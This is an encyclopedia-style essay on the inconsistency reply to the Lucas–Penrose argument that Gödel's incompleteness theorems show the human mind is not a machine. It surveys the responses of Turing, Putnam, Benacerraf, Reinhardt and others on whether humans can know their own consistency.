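# The inconsistency reply to the Lucas–Penrose Gödelian argument against machine minds

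## What does the Gödelian argument say, and where does it assume consistency?

The Gödelian argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, two results in mathematical logic published in 1931, to conclude that the human mind is not a machine. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in 1959, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it thirty years later. They argue against mechanism, the thesis that what a human mind can prove is the output of some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory). Lucas and Penrose hold that for any such machine, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the machine cannot prove but a human can see to be true. The standard objection, the inconsistency reply, is that a human can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the machine never contradicts itself, and that nobody has shown that humans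 could know this about a machine equal to themselves.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction counts as infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can recognise each one by its form. A program can also list the theorems by going through all finite sequences of formulas and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. In what follows, T is any formal system that contains elementary arithmetic, and "T proves A" means only that a proof of A from T's axioms exists.

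The listing program is a Turing machine, so every formal system has a matching machine. The converse also holds. Benacerraf (2003) states in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 paper, that for every theorem-proving machine there is a formal system whose theorems are exactly what the machine prints. Lucas (1961) argued for this informally in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. A machine has finitely many types of operation and finitely many initial assumptions. If the assumptions are written as axioms and the operations as rules, a record of the machine's run becomes a proof. Adding a randomising device makes no difference, provided that it chooses only among permitted steps, because the question is what the machine could print given enough time. The question for people is likewise what they could prove. Someone who proves seventeen theorems in a lifetime, to use Benacerraf's figure,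 may have been capable of proving infinitely many.

T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, a system that proves one contradiction proves every sentence. Suppose T proves both A and not-A. From A, it follows that "A or B" is provable for any sentence B. From "A or B" and not-A, B follows, even if B is 0 = 1. A system is therefore consistent exactly if there is at least one sentence it does not prove.

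Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. T is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, since A and not-A are never both true, but a consistent system may be unsound. Writers on the Gödelian argument often treat the two properties as the same. Lucas wrote at the start of his article that a consistent system proves only truths, though some pages later he correctly described a system with a false axiom as consistent but unsound. A core objection to Lucas and Penrose in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) is that humans cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. That worry is fair, but the disputed step requires only consistency.

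### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and to every finite string of formulas. The relation "x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y" then becomes a relation between numbers that can be checked by calculation, and T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the calculation. This lets us write two sentences in the language of arithmetic. Con(T) is the sentence that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. G(T), the Gödel sentence of T, is true if and only if T does not prove G(T). Gödel's construction supplies an equivalence, provable in T, between G(T) and the sentence "no number codes a proof in T of G(T)", which is enough for the Gödelian argument. People usually gloss G(T) as "T does not prove this sentence", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on this gloss because the construction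 supplies only the equivalence.

The first incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, there is a sentence that T neither proves nor disproves.

The second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The Gödelian argument uses one half of the first theorem, the half on which T does not prove G(T). The reasoning is short.

1. Suppose T proves G(T). Then some number n codes the proof.
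2. T can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of G(T). So T proves that some number codes a proof of G(T).
3. By the equivalence, T then proves not-G(T) as well as G(T), and T is inconsistent.
4. So if T is consistent, T does not prove G(T).
5. G(T) is true exactly if T does not prove it. So if T is consistent, G(T) is true.

Gödel also showed that T does not prove not-G(T), but for this he needed a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. Logicians now usually weaken that assumption to 1-consistency, which means roughly that T never proves a false sentence of the form "some number has property P", where calculation can settle whether a given number has P. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that T neither proves nor disproves as long as T is consistent.

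The reasoning in steps 1 to 4 is about finite strings, which can be coded as numbers, so it can be carried out within a system T that has roughly the strength of Peano arithmetic. T therefore proves the conclusion, written in the language of arithmetic as "if Con(T), then G(T)". The second theorem follows because if T also proved Con(T), it would prove G(T), and by step 3 it would be inconsistent.

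The mathematics is not in doubt, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives computer-checked versions of both theorems. Artemov (2026) disputes what the second one means. In *Provability of Consistency*, he argues that Con(T), taken for Peano arithmetic, is a stronger claim than consistency, because the axioms also admit unintended interpretations whose "numbers" include infinite objects that code no actual proof. He replaces Con(T) with an infinite series of sentences, "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not", and so on. Peano arithmetic proves every sentence in the series by a uniform method, and also proves that the method always works. Artemov concludes that this undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument. His result seems to bear on that argument less than he suggests, because Peano arithmetic still does not prove its own Gödel sentence,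 which is the sentence Lucas needs, and over the actual natural numbers Con(T) is true exactly if T is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959, and the journal *Philosophy* published it in 1961. Its core argument has four steps.

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. If some machine matches what a given person can prove, its output is the set of theorems of some T, and T contains elementary arithmetic, because the person can do elementary arithmetic.
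2. T does not prove G(T), so the machine cannot produce G(T) as true.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(T) is true.
4. So the person is not that machine.

Since T could have been any system, Lucas concludes that no machine matches the person and that mechanism is false. He claims that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. Even if a machine outdid a person at everything else, this one failure would still show the difference.

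A mechanist will want to give the machine the missing sentence by adding G(T) to T as an axiom. Lucas allows this but replies that it only produces another machine. The enlarged system proves G(T) in a single line, but it has a new Gödel sentence, which it does not prove. Building in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end does not help either. The rule has a finite specification, so the result is still a formal system, and Gödel's construction applies to it. Lucas compares the situation to the natural numbers, where there is a greater number than any given one, but no number greater than all of them. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003), he looks back on his argument and calls it "a schema for constructing a disproof", to be worked afresh against each machine that a mechanist proposes.

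Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it against critics in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to Lucas's *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), Penrose starts from a related theorem of Turing's and considers the whole community of mathematicians, whereas Lucas considers one person.

### The missing premise

Step 3 of Lucas's argument does not follow from Gödel's theorem, which has, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "a conditional form". To reach the truth of G(T) a person needs two premises:

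- 3a. If T is consistent, G(T) is true.
- 3b. T is consistent.

Step 3a is a mathematical result that gives the person no advantage, because T also proves "if Con(T), then G(T)". Any difference between the person and the machine must therefore come from 3b. Step 2 depends on 3b too, since an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including G(T). Lucas recognized this in 1961, writing that to fault the machine, one must be able to say that it is consistent, "and there is no absolute proof of this". He thought he could justify the premise by other means, but Hilary Putnam and Benacerraf, among his earliest critics, objected to the lack of proof.

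*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng 2019) gives a short proof that no program can decide, for every machine, whether the machine's output is consistent. Suppose there were such a program. Then someone could build a machine M that goes through all machines, picks out the consistent ones, and prints for each a true sentence which that machine does not prove. Gödel's construction supplies such a sentence. M prints only truths, so it is consistent and must be one of the machines it picks out. It must then print a sentence that it does not print, which is a contradiction. A person who could tell the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones in every case would therefore be doing something that no machine can do, and a mechanist has no reason to grant at the outset that such a person exists.

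Most people grant 3b for Peano arithmetic. Its axioms look plainly true of the natural numbers, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the system consistent using transfinite induction, an extension of induction beyond the finite numbers that Peano arithmetic does not itself prove. So its Gödel sentence is true, and people have good grounds for affirming it. It follows that these people are not machines that prove exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic, which a mechanist can accept. Other machines can do the same, since second-order arithmetic, a stronger formal system that also deals with sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument needs 3b for a system that matches everything a person can prove, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* observes, it is not clear that people can step outside themselves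 in the way that they can step outside Peano arithmetic.

Let T be an enormous inconsistent system whose shortest proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone ever to write out. Every theorem that people have inspected looks right. But because T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G(T). Since G(T) is true exactly if T does not prove it, G(T) is false. A careful logician who examines T, finds nothing wrong and follows Gödel's reasoning will wrongly conclude that G(T) is true and that the machine cannot prove it. "Seeing" the truth of G(T) need not feel different from the same experience with Peano arithmetic. In a later talk, published by Leadership University, Lucas grants that without consistency the Gödel sentence "could be provable and false". Able logicians have made similar mistakes. In July 1932 Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness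 results would not apply to Church's own new system of logic, which Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved inconsistent.

A third system, U, shows that a system can be consistent but unsound. U is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is U, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But U is unsound, because the new axiom is false. Premise 3b still holds for U, so G(U) is true and U does not prove it.

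U is also a counterexample to the reply that adding a Gödel sentence always yields a new machine with a new unprovable truth. U proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Since U contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, it also proves that U is inconsistent, and therefore proves not-G(U). Adding the true sentence G(U) makes the enlarged machine inconsistent, so it proves everything. Cheng concludes more generally that the consistency of T does not guarantee the consistency of T with Con(T) added. Extending the machine repeatedly, as Lucas describes, requires a stronger initial premise than 3b, and 1-consistency is sufficient.

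### Two versions of the inconsistency reply

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways a mechanist can exploit the gap. On the unknown-consistency version, humans may be consistent machines but cannot establish that they are. The mechanist can allow that 3b is true of the system T that matches a given person, but denies that the person knows it. G(T) is then true as well, but the person is no better placed to prove it than the machine is. Both can prove that if T is consistent then G(T) holds, but neither can prove G(T) itself.

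On the actual-inconsistency version, humans may in fact be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. In that case 3b is false, steps 2 and 3 of Lucas's argument both fail, and the machine can produce every sentence. Unlike the other version, this one requires the mechanist to explain why people do not assert 0 = 1 and everything else, since an inconsistent system with classical logic proves 0 = 1 as readily as it proves G(T).

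## What did Turing, Putnam and Benacerraf reply?

Alan Turing answered the Gödelian argument in 1947, fourteen years before Lucas published it, and returned to it several times until about 1951. He called it the mathematical objection to intelligent machines. Putnam and Benacerraf replied in the 1960s. Turing's answer is about making mistakes, Putnam's is about proving that a machine is consistent, and Benacerraf's is about knowing which machine one is.

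### Turing: machines that may be wrong

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk on the planned Automatic Computing Engine, Turing (1947) answered an argument against intelligent machines. The argument starts from theorems showing that, for some logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician in the same position would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but people tend to disregard those blunders and let the mathematician try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems leave open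 how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing illustrated the point with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. A teacher set the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss wrote down 483 at once, presumably because he saw that the terms rise by equal steps and used a shortcut. Turing then imagined a class that gets five such sums and then 23 + 34 + 45 + …, in which the ninth term is 112 where the pattern requires 111. Gauss might miss the irregularity, use the same shortcut and get the sum wrong, while a less gifted child who adds term by term gets it right. In a radio talk of about 1951, Turing called the danger of mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on new methods.

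In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing restated the objection for a machine that answers an interrogator's written questions, using his own theorem about computing machines in place of Gödel's. The critical question is "Will the following machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", followed by a description of a machine related in a certain way to the one under interrogation. Turing did not spell out the relation, but a simple one is enough. If M is the machine under interrogation, M′ can be built to answer "Yes" exactly if M answers "No" to the critical question about M′.

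- If M answers "Yes", M′ never does, and M is wrong.
- If M answers "No", M′ answers "Yes", and M is wrong again.
- If M never answers, M′ never answers "Yes". The correct answer is "No", and M fails to give it.

Turing's short reply was that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits. He thought this reply was not enough, because catching a machine in a wrong answer does give people a feeling of superiority. He added that humans give wrong answers too often to take much pride in this, and that each success is over only one machine, while others may be cleverer. The last point does little to weaken Lucas's argument. Lucas replied in 1961 that beating one machine at a time is enough, since a mechanist has to say that some single machine matches the mind.

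Turing's reply concerns fallibility, but the example of M also raises the question of how anyone knows that a machine is consistent. If M gives a definite answer, anyone who understands the construction can tell that it is wrong, whatever M is like. If M has been silent for a long time, a person who wants to answer "No" needs a reason to think that M will stay silent forever, and the obvious reason would be that M never gives a wrong answer. This premise about M's reliability plays the same role as premise 3b in Lucas's argument (that T is consistent). Turing did not ask how a human would know it.

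Scholars disagree about Turing's full answer. In the radio talk, he granted that in some cases where the machine fails, "a mathematician would be able to" give an answer, which goes further than his short reply suggests. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) attributes to him the view that a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but becomes equivalent to a different one when it learns a new method of proof. Copeland relies partly on letters of about 1940 to the mathematician Max Newman, in which Turing wrote of "different machines allowing different sets of proofs". Gualtiero Piccinini, who had drawn attention to the same idea in 2003, stressed that Turing wanted machines that could alter their own instructions. *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) also holds that the machine in Turing's test is "enhanced"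 rather than static. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges believes that Turing gave up an earlier interest in uncomputable mental operations around 1941, but Copeland finds no textual evidence of such a change.

On Copeland's reading, Turing's answer may not help the mechanist Lucas attacks. Gödel remarked to the logician Hao Wang that if a series of machines develops by a mechanical plan, one machine can summarise the whole series. The Gödelian argument would then apply to that machine. If the plan is not mechanical, no Turing machine matches what the mind can prove over its whole development, and mechanism in Lucas's sense is false even though the mind is a machine at every moment. Copeland guesses that Turing would have named randomness as the uncomputable element.

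### Putnam and Rogers: who can prove consistency?

Putnam's 1960 essay *Minds and Machines* replied to Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman rather than to Lucas. Their popular book *Gödel's Proof* had drawn an anti-mechanist conclusion from the incompleteness theorems. Lucas knew the objection before he published. He had gone to Princeton in 1957 and tried out his ideas on Putnam, who was not persuaded.

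Putnam argues that the person and T can both prove "if T is consistent, then G(T)", so the person can outdo T only by proving that T is consistent. The person is unlikely to manage this if T is complicated enough to match a human being. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls this the best counterargument to Lucas, and compares a machine that has so far behaved sensibly to a housemate of fifteen years who one day begins to say completely insane things.

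There is a stronger reason than T's complexity to doubt that the person could prove T consistent. Suppose that T is consistent and proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that the person can prove. If the person could prove Con(T), T would prove it too, and by the second incompleteness theorem T would be inconsistent, contrary to the supposition. So if mechanism is true and T is the person's own system, the person cannot prove Con(T), however simple T is. Lucas therefore cannot simply assume that the person can prove it, because that assumption already implies that the person differs from T.

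This limit applies to proof, and Rucker goes too far in treating a systematic proof as the only solid reason to believe that a machine is consistent. Nobody has proved standard set theory consistent from weaker assumptions, but mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is some reason to believe it is consistent.

The logician Hartley Rogers had made a similar point before Putnam's essay appeared. In *Minds, Machines and Godel*, Lucas cites mimeographed lecture notes from 1957 in which Rogers argued that Gödel's first theorem does not count against mechanism unless humans have some special attribute that lets them "assert [their] own consistency while still remaining consistent". No consistent machine of the relevant kind can do this, by the second theorem, at least if the assertion takes the form of a proof of Con(T). An anti-mechanist must then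 show that humans can. Rogers thus moved the question from people's insight into G(T) to their insight into themselves, which Benacerraf later examined.

Lucas reports another suggestion by Putnam, that humans may be machines, but inconsistent ones. This is the actual-inconsistency version of the reply. Turing's answer also allows the machine to go wrong, but he had in mind a machine that is right most of the time. In the radio talk, he considered a machine that sooner or later makes every possible statement, and he dismissed its verdicts as "quite worthless". An inconsistent system with classical logic is such a machine, since it proves every statement.

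### Benacerraf: which machine am I?

Benacerraf began by arguing that a mathematical theorem yields a philosophical conclusion only with the help of philosophical premises. Gödel's theorems therefore usually refute a combination of views, and further argument is needed to show which of them to reject. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, accepts this much as "entirely valid".

Benacerraf then asked what Lucas can do that a machine, which he called Maud, cannot. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Maud's Gödel sentence from Maud's own axioms, so Lucas cannot produce one either. If informal arguments are allowed, it is not clear that Maud cannot give them too, since Maud can prove the same conditional as Lucas. Lucas could move to a stronger system in which the Gödel sentence is an axiom, but Maud can also prove that the sentence is a theorem of that system. To do more than Maud, Lucas must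 be able to prove the new axiom itself, in some sense of "prove" that is not tied to any one formal system. If he can do this for every machine, he is not a machine, but Benacerraf found very little reason to believe that he can.

Benacerraf was willing to grant that Lucas could find a fault in every machine a mechanist proposes. But the mechanist is only human and may be able to devise only fairly simple machines, so Lucas's success against those would not show that he could find a fault in every possible machine.

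Benacerraf next tried to build the best argument he could on Lucas's behalf. He wrote it in the first person, but in the version below the reasoner is a mathematician called Ann.

1. Let S be the set of sentences that Ann can prove, in a sense of "prove" that guarantees truth. Let S* be S together with everything that follows from it by logic. Ann herself may be unable to prove some members of S*, because the deductions are too long for her to follow.
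2. All the sentences in S are true, and logic leads from truths only to truths. So S* is consistent.
3. Ann can go through steps 1 and 2 herself, so she can prove that S* is consistent. She can also prove that any machine whose output lies within S* is consistent.

Now suppose that there is a formal system T, given to Ann by its program, that meets three conditions:

- (a) Ann can prove that T contains elementary arithmetic.
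- (b) Ann can prove that all of T's theorems lie within S*.
- (c) T proves everything in S*.

Condition (c) is the mechanist's supposition that some machine can prove everything that Ann can. The contradiction follows in four steps.

4. By (b) and step 3, it follows from what Ann can prove that T is consistent.
5. Because Ann has T's program and can prove (a), she can write out the arithmetical sentence Con(T) and show that it is true exactly if T is consistent. So Con(T) is in S*.
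6. By (c), T proves Con(T). By the second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.
7. By (b), T's theorems all lie within S*, so S* is inconsistent too. This contradicts step 2.

At least one of (a), (b) and (c) must therefore be false. Lucas concludes that (c) is false, but the derivation gives no reason to reject (c) rather than (a) or (b). A mechanist can keep (c) and reject (b) by holding that some machine proves everything Ann can, but that she cannot prove that its output lies within hers. Benacerraf set aside the possibility that (a) fails and summed up the result by saying that if he is a Turing machine, his nature bars him from obeying Socrates' injunction "know thyself".

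The result is slightly stronger than this slogan suggests. Condition (c) requires only that T can in fact prove everything in S*, whether or not Ann knows this. Suppose an engineer hands her a machine that runs her own program, along with a full printout, but doesn't tell her what it is. She still cannot prove both that the machine contains arithmetic and that she can prove everything it can. After hearing Benacerraf explain this, one person concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, but Benacerraf declined to take sides.

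In step 3 Ann does prove that she is consistent, and the mechanist need not deny it. But if T matches her, she cannot prove it in the form Con(T), because that sentence encodes T's program. The derivation needs a program description of T, meaning a way of naming the machine from which Ann can work out its program and so its Gödel sentence. "The machine with the same output as Ann" is not a program description. If she has a sealed box and is not allowed to look inside, she may be unable to work out its program from what it prints. Similarly, someone can know that the oldest person in France lives in France without being able to say of any named person that they live there.

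The inconsistency reply therefore does not depend on the claim that humans cannot know they are consistent. Even if Lucas knows that he is consistent, he must also connect this knowledge with a particular program to reach G(T), and Benacerraf's argument shows that a person who is a machine could not prove that connection.

But Benacerraf himself raised a difficulty with this derivation in an appendix. Step 2 relies on the principle that whatever Ann can prove is true. Gödel's method yields a sentence D that is true exactly if Ann cannot prove D. If Ann can prove D, then by the principle D is true, and so she cannot prove it. Therefore she cannot prove D, which makes D true. But this reasoning is a proof of D that Ann can follow, so she can prove D after all. The contradiction arises without assuming anything about machines. It puts Benacerraf's derivation in doubt, since premises that already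 contradict each other prove nothing about (a), (b) and (c). He hoped that a repaired version of the principles would still support his conclusion, and left the repair to another paper.

### Knowing that one is a machine

Later logicians found such a repair in epistemic arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic with an added operator for "it is known that". The operator attaches to a whole sentence, as "not" does, rather than expressing a property of code numbers, so Gödel's method of self-reference cannot produce a sentence like D. The knower is an idealised human mathematician. Under the principles as Cheng states them, she knows all logical truths and whatever follows from known sentences by a single step of inference. She knows only what is true, and when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. She also knows the axioms of arithmetic and these principles themselves.

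William Reinhardt used an extension of this system, with a truth predicate, to distinguish three forms of mechanism. In the table, "matches" means that the program lists exactly the arithmetical sentences that the knower can know.

| Thesis | Status in epistemic arithmetic with truth |
|---|---|
| Some program matches the knower. | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The knower knows that some program matches her. | Consistent (Carlson) |
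| There is a particular program that the knower knows to match her. | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

The refutation of the last thesis closely resembles Benacerraf's derivation. If Ann knows that a given program matches her, and knows that whatever she knows is true, then she knows that the program's output is consistent. Since she has the program, she knows this in the form Con(T). Because the program matches her, it also lists Con(T), which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

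Timothy Carlson's theorem, published in 2000, is more surprising, because it allows Ann to know that she is a machine as long as she does not know which one. Knowing that she is some machine differs from knowing of a particular machine that she is it only in the order of "knows" and "there is". Similarly, someone can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. The theorem answers the suspicion that Benacerraf's mechanist holds an incoherent position. It does not show that anyone is a machine, and it assumes a knower who knows every logical truth, which real people fall far short of.

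Cheng adds that even if some program matches Ann, no computable procedure can pick out all the programs that do. This follows from Rice's theorem, a general result about what a program can determine about other programs. Rice's theorem alone does not rule out Ann recognising one matching program by luck or special insight, but Reinhardt's theorem does.

"Known" has to mean "known with mathematical certainty" here. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, points out that if an idealised version of him is a certain Turing machine, he cannot prove that he is that machine, but he may have very good inductive evidence for it. Brain science might supply such evidence. The evidence would also support Con(T), but it would not let him prove Con(T), so T need not prove it either and no contradiction arises.

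Gödel held much the same view of what his theorems allow. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are arithmetical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He added that both might be true. The disjunction follows easily if everything the mind can prove is true. Suppose that some T lists exactly the arithmetical sentences the mind can prove. T is then sound, so G(T) is true and T does not prove it. The mind therefore cannot prove G(T), and it cannot prove the negation, which is false. Reinhardt showed that the disjunction is provable in epistemic arithmetic with truth.

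Gödel believed the first half of the disjunction and rejected the second, because he shared David Hilbert's conviction that human reason can settle every mathematical problem. He told Wang that his theorem and this conviction together imply that the mind is not mechanical. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either half alone. In a 1972 note to Wang, which Copeland quotes, he allowed that there may be a theorem-proving machine that is in fact equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover it empirically, though they could not prove that it was equivalent or that it yielded only correct theorems of arithmetic.

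## Can Lucas show that the mind, or the machine said to match it, is consistent?

Lucas admits that he has no formal proof of premise 3b, that T is consistent, but he thinks other considerations support it. He offered several between 1961 and 1996, some about T itself and others about the person. Those about the person are relevant to 3b because the mechanist says the person and T have the same output, so if the person is consistent, T must be too.

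### Are people too selective to be inconsistent?

An inconsistent system with classical logic proves every sentence, but people do not assert every sentence. In 1961 Lucas took this as evidence that people are not inconsistent machines. He argued that we distinguish statements we think true from those we think false, and that when someone is prepared to say anything at all, we conclude that he has "lost his mind".

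This works against a machine that has already drawn every consequence of its axioms. But a machine whose shortest proof of a contradiction is too long to write out will look as selective as a mathematician for as long as anyone watches it. In a 1990 lecture Lucas described a machine of this kind and conceded that against it "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that a mechanist who thinks all minds are ultimately inconsistent cannot present mechanism as the conclusion of rational argument. That seems too quick. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, points out that when contradictions turned up in set theory over a hundred years ago, mathematics went on working in its normal domains. A remote contradiction does not make every argument worthless, and the mechanist's may be one of the good ones.

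A mechanist could also say that our logic stops a contradiction from spreading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Many of them drop the step from "A or B" and not-A to B. In 1961 Lucas had considered a cruder device, a machine that rejects the longer of two proofs whenever it has proved both a sentence and its negation. He objected that such a machine uses a rule of inference on one occasion and refuses it on another only to stay out of trouble. A logic that never had the rule escapes this objection. But mathematicians use the rule all the time, so a mechanist who takes this route must explain away a lot of ordinary mathematics. The better reply is that there may be a buried contradiction. The mechanist need not claim that there is one, only that selectivity gives no assurance that there isn't.

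### Mistakes and their correction

Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but he says their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep both halves. In his 1968 reply to Benacerraf, Lucas added that when naive set theory proved inconsistent, mathematicians replaced it. He concluded that a rational agent's output is a series of formal systems governed by a principle of non-contradiction.

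In a 1998 article, *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism*, Shapiro asked which mind the argument is about. Actual mathematicians make mistakes, some of which nobody catches, so the total of what they assert may well be inconsistent even if they correct every contradiction they find. Lucas therefore needs an idealised mathematician who never makes mistakes, but that mathematician is consistent only by stipulation.

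The stipulation may be harmless. The philosopher Peter Koellner also states mechanism as a thesis about an idealised mind and an idealised machine. Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, finds it plausible that what humans can prove with mathematical certainty is true by definition, and so consistent. For Raatikainen, the open question is whether a given T is consistent. As Benacerraf argued, people could know that they are consistent without knowing whether T is.

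Lucas also claimed that a machine that corrects its own mistakes would still be subject to Gödel's results. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, partly supports him. Savelyev considers a machine that can withdraw sentences it has asserted, and counts only those it never withdraws. Even if no program can list these sentences, they do not prove their own 1-consistency, provided that they include Peano arithmetic and are 1-consistent. Anyone who wants to use this limit must therefore know that the machine's settled output is 1-consistent, which is more than premise 3b requires.

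### Arguments from outside the system

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, but people may still establish it by other means. One critic asked who says humans can know that arithmetic is consistent. "Well, Gentzen for a start", Lucas answered in a 1996 talk. Gentzen assigned to each proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal, a number from a series that continues beyond all the finite numbers. He showed that anyone who had a proof of a contradiction could turn it into another with a smaller ordinal, and repeat this without end. But a descending series of ordinals always stops after finitely many steps, so Peano arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction.

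That last principle, for the ordinals Gentzen used, is the part that lies outside Peano arithmetic. Lucas grants that the outside principles must be consistent, and that critics can question whether they are. This is a minor worry for Peano arithmetic, but the Gödelian argument needs a consistency proof for a T that matches everything the person can prove. Outside principles cannot help with such a T, because it already proves any arithmetical sentence the person can prove with them.

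To show consistency, Lucas appealed in 1961 to informal arguments that nobody can completely formalise. Raatikainen replies that a mechanist can accept such arguments if they fall short of mathematical certainty, since mechanism is about what people can prove. If the arguments are mathematically certain, then people can prove things from axioms that nobody could formalise even in principle. That claim is stronger than the one the Gödelian argument would establish if it worked, and Gödel's theorems do not imply it.

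Lucas's own example shows how hard the outside route can be. In 1968 he asked whether he could prove T consistent if T were equivalent to New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine had proposed in 1937. Naive set theory lets any condition define a set, and Bertrand Russell had derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Quine let a condition define a set only if its variables can be numbered so that y's number is one higher than x's wherever "x is a member of y" appears, and the two numbers are equal wherever "x = y" appears. No numbering works for "x is not a member of x", so Quine's rule does not allow that condition to define Russell's set.

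Other contradictions might have remained. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine's set*, recounts that in 1953 Ernst Specker proved that New Foundations contradicts the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory. People who cared about the system then worried that it might be inconsistent. In 1995 Holmes showed that New Foundations is consistent if and only if another theory is, but that theory was so strange that Holmes no longer held a belief either way.

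Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, eventually set out a proof of consistency. Wilshaw (2024), in *New Foundations is consistent*, checked a version of it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean verified that Holmes's other theory has a model, and an argument on paper shows that New Foundations is consistent if that theory has a model. The proof uses standard set theory, so anyone who relies on the proof must trust standard set theory.

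This outcome partly supports Lucas, because people now have excellent grounds for affirming the Gödel sentence of New Foundations. But getting those grounds took 87 years and a very difficult construction. In 1968 Lucas could follow Gödel's reasoning but still could not tell whether the sentence was true.

In June 1902 Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the contradiction he had found also arose in Frege's system of logic. In the notes to his 1996 talk, Lucas quotes the logician Martin Davis, who lists Frege, Haskell Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser as great logicians who proposed serious systems that later proved inconsistent. Lucas also quotes George Boolos, who suggests that, for all we know, we are in the same position with standard set theory as Frege was with his own system before Russell's letter arrived.

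Lucas replies that knowledge does not require infallibility. A person with good reasons can say "I know it, although I might conceivably be wrong". This is sensible, but the same standard has to apply to the machine as well as the person. Suppose that T proves everything that a person has good but fallible grounds to affirm. If that includes Con(T), then T is inconsistent by the second theorem. This would be absurd if the grounds were mathematical proofs, but it is hardly surprising when they are fallible. An author can have good reason to believe each sentence in a book and also to believe that the book contains a mistake.

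### Must thought presuppose its own consistency?

In 1961 Lucas also argued that people must assume their own consistency "if thought is to be possible at all". In 1976 he compared this assumption to that of the uniformity of nature, which people need before they can start reasoning and so cannot establish as a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if we must assume we are consistent, we might not be.

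Lucas says in his 1968 paper that consistency is also partly a matter of decision, and he calls the belief in it "an act of faith". People can decide to correct every contradiction they find, but that does not ensure that none are left.

The presupposition would not separate people from machines either. An engineer can build a machine that relies on its earlier results and withdraws one whenever two conflict. Such a machine depends on its own consistency much as people depend on theirs, without having to print Con(T). People who take the consistency of their thinking for granted are also not asserting Con(T) for any particular T.

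### Can the mechanist be made to supply the premise?

From 1968 on, Lucas's main defence was that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency. He presents the Gödelian argument as a dialogue. The mechanist names a system T and claims that it matches Lucas, and Lucas asks whether T proves G(T).

- If the mechanist says yes, then T is inconsistent, and Lucas dismisses it as a model of the mind.
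- If the mechanist says no, then there is a sentence that T does not prove, so T is consistent. G(T) is therefore true, and Lucas can affirm it although T cannot prove it.

A mechanist who does not know the answer, Lucas says, should go away and find out before expecting anyone to take the claim seriously.

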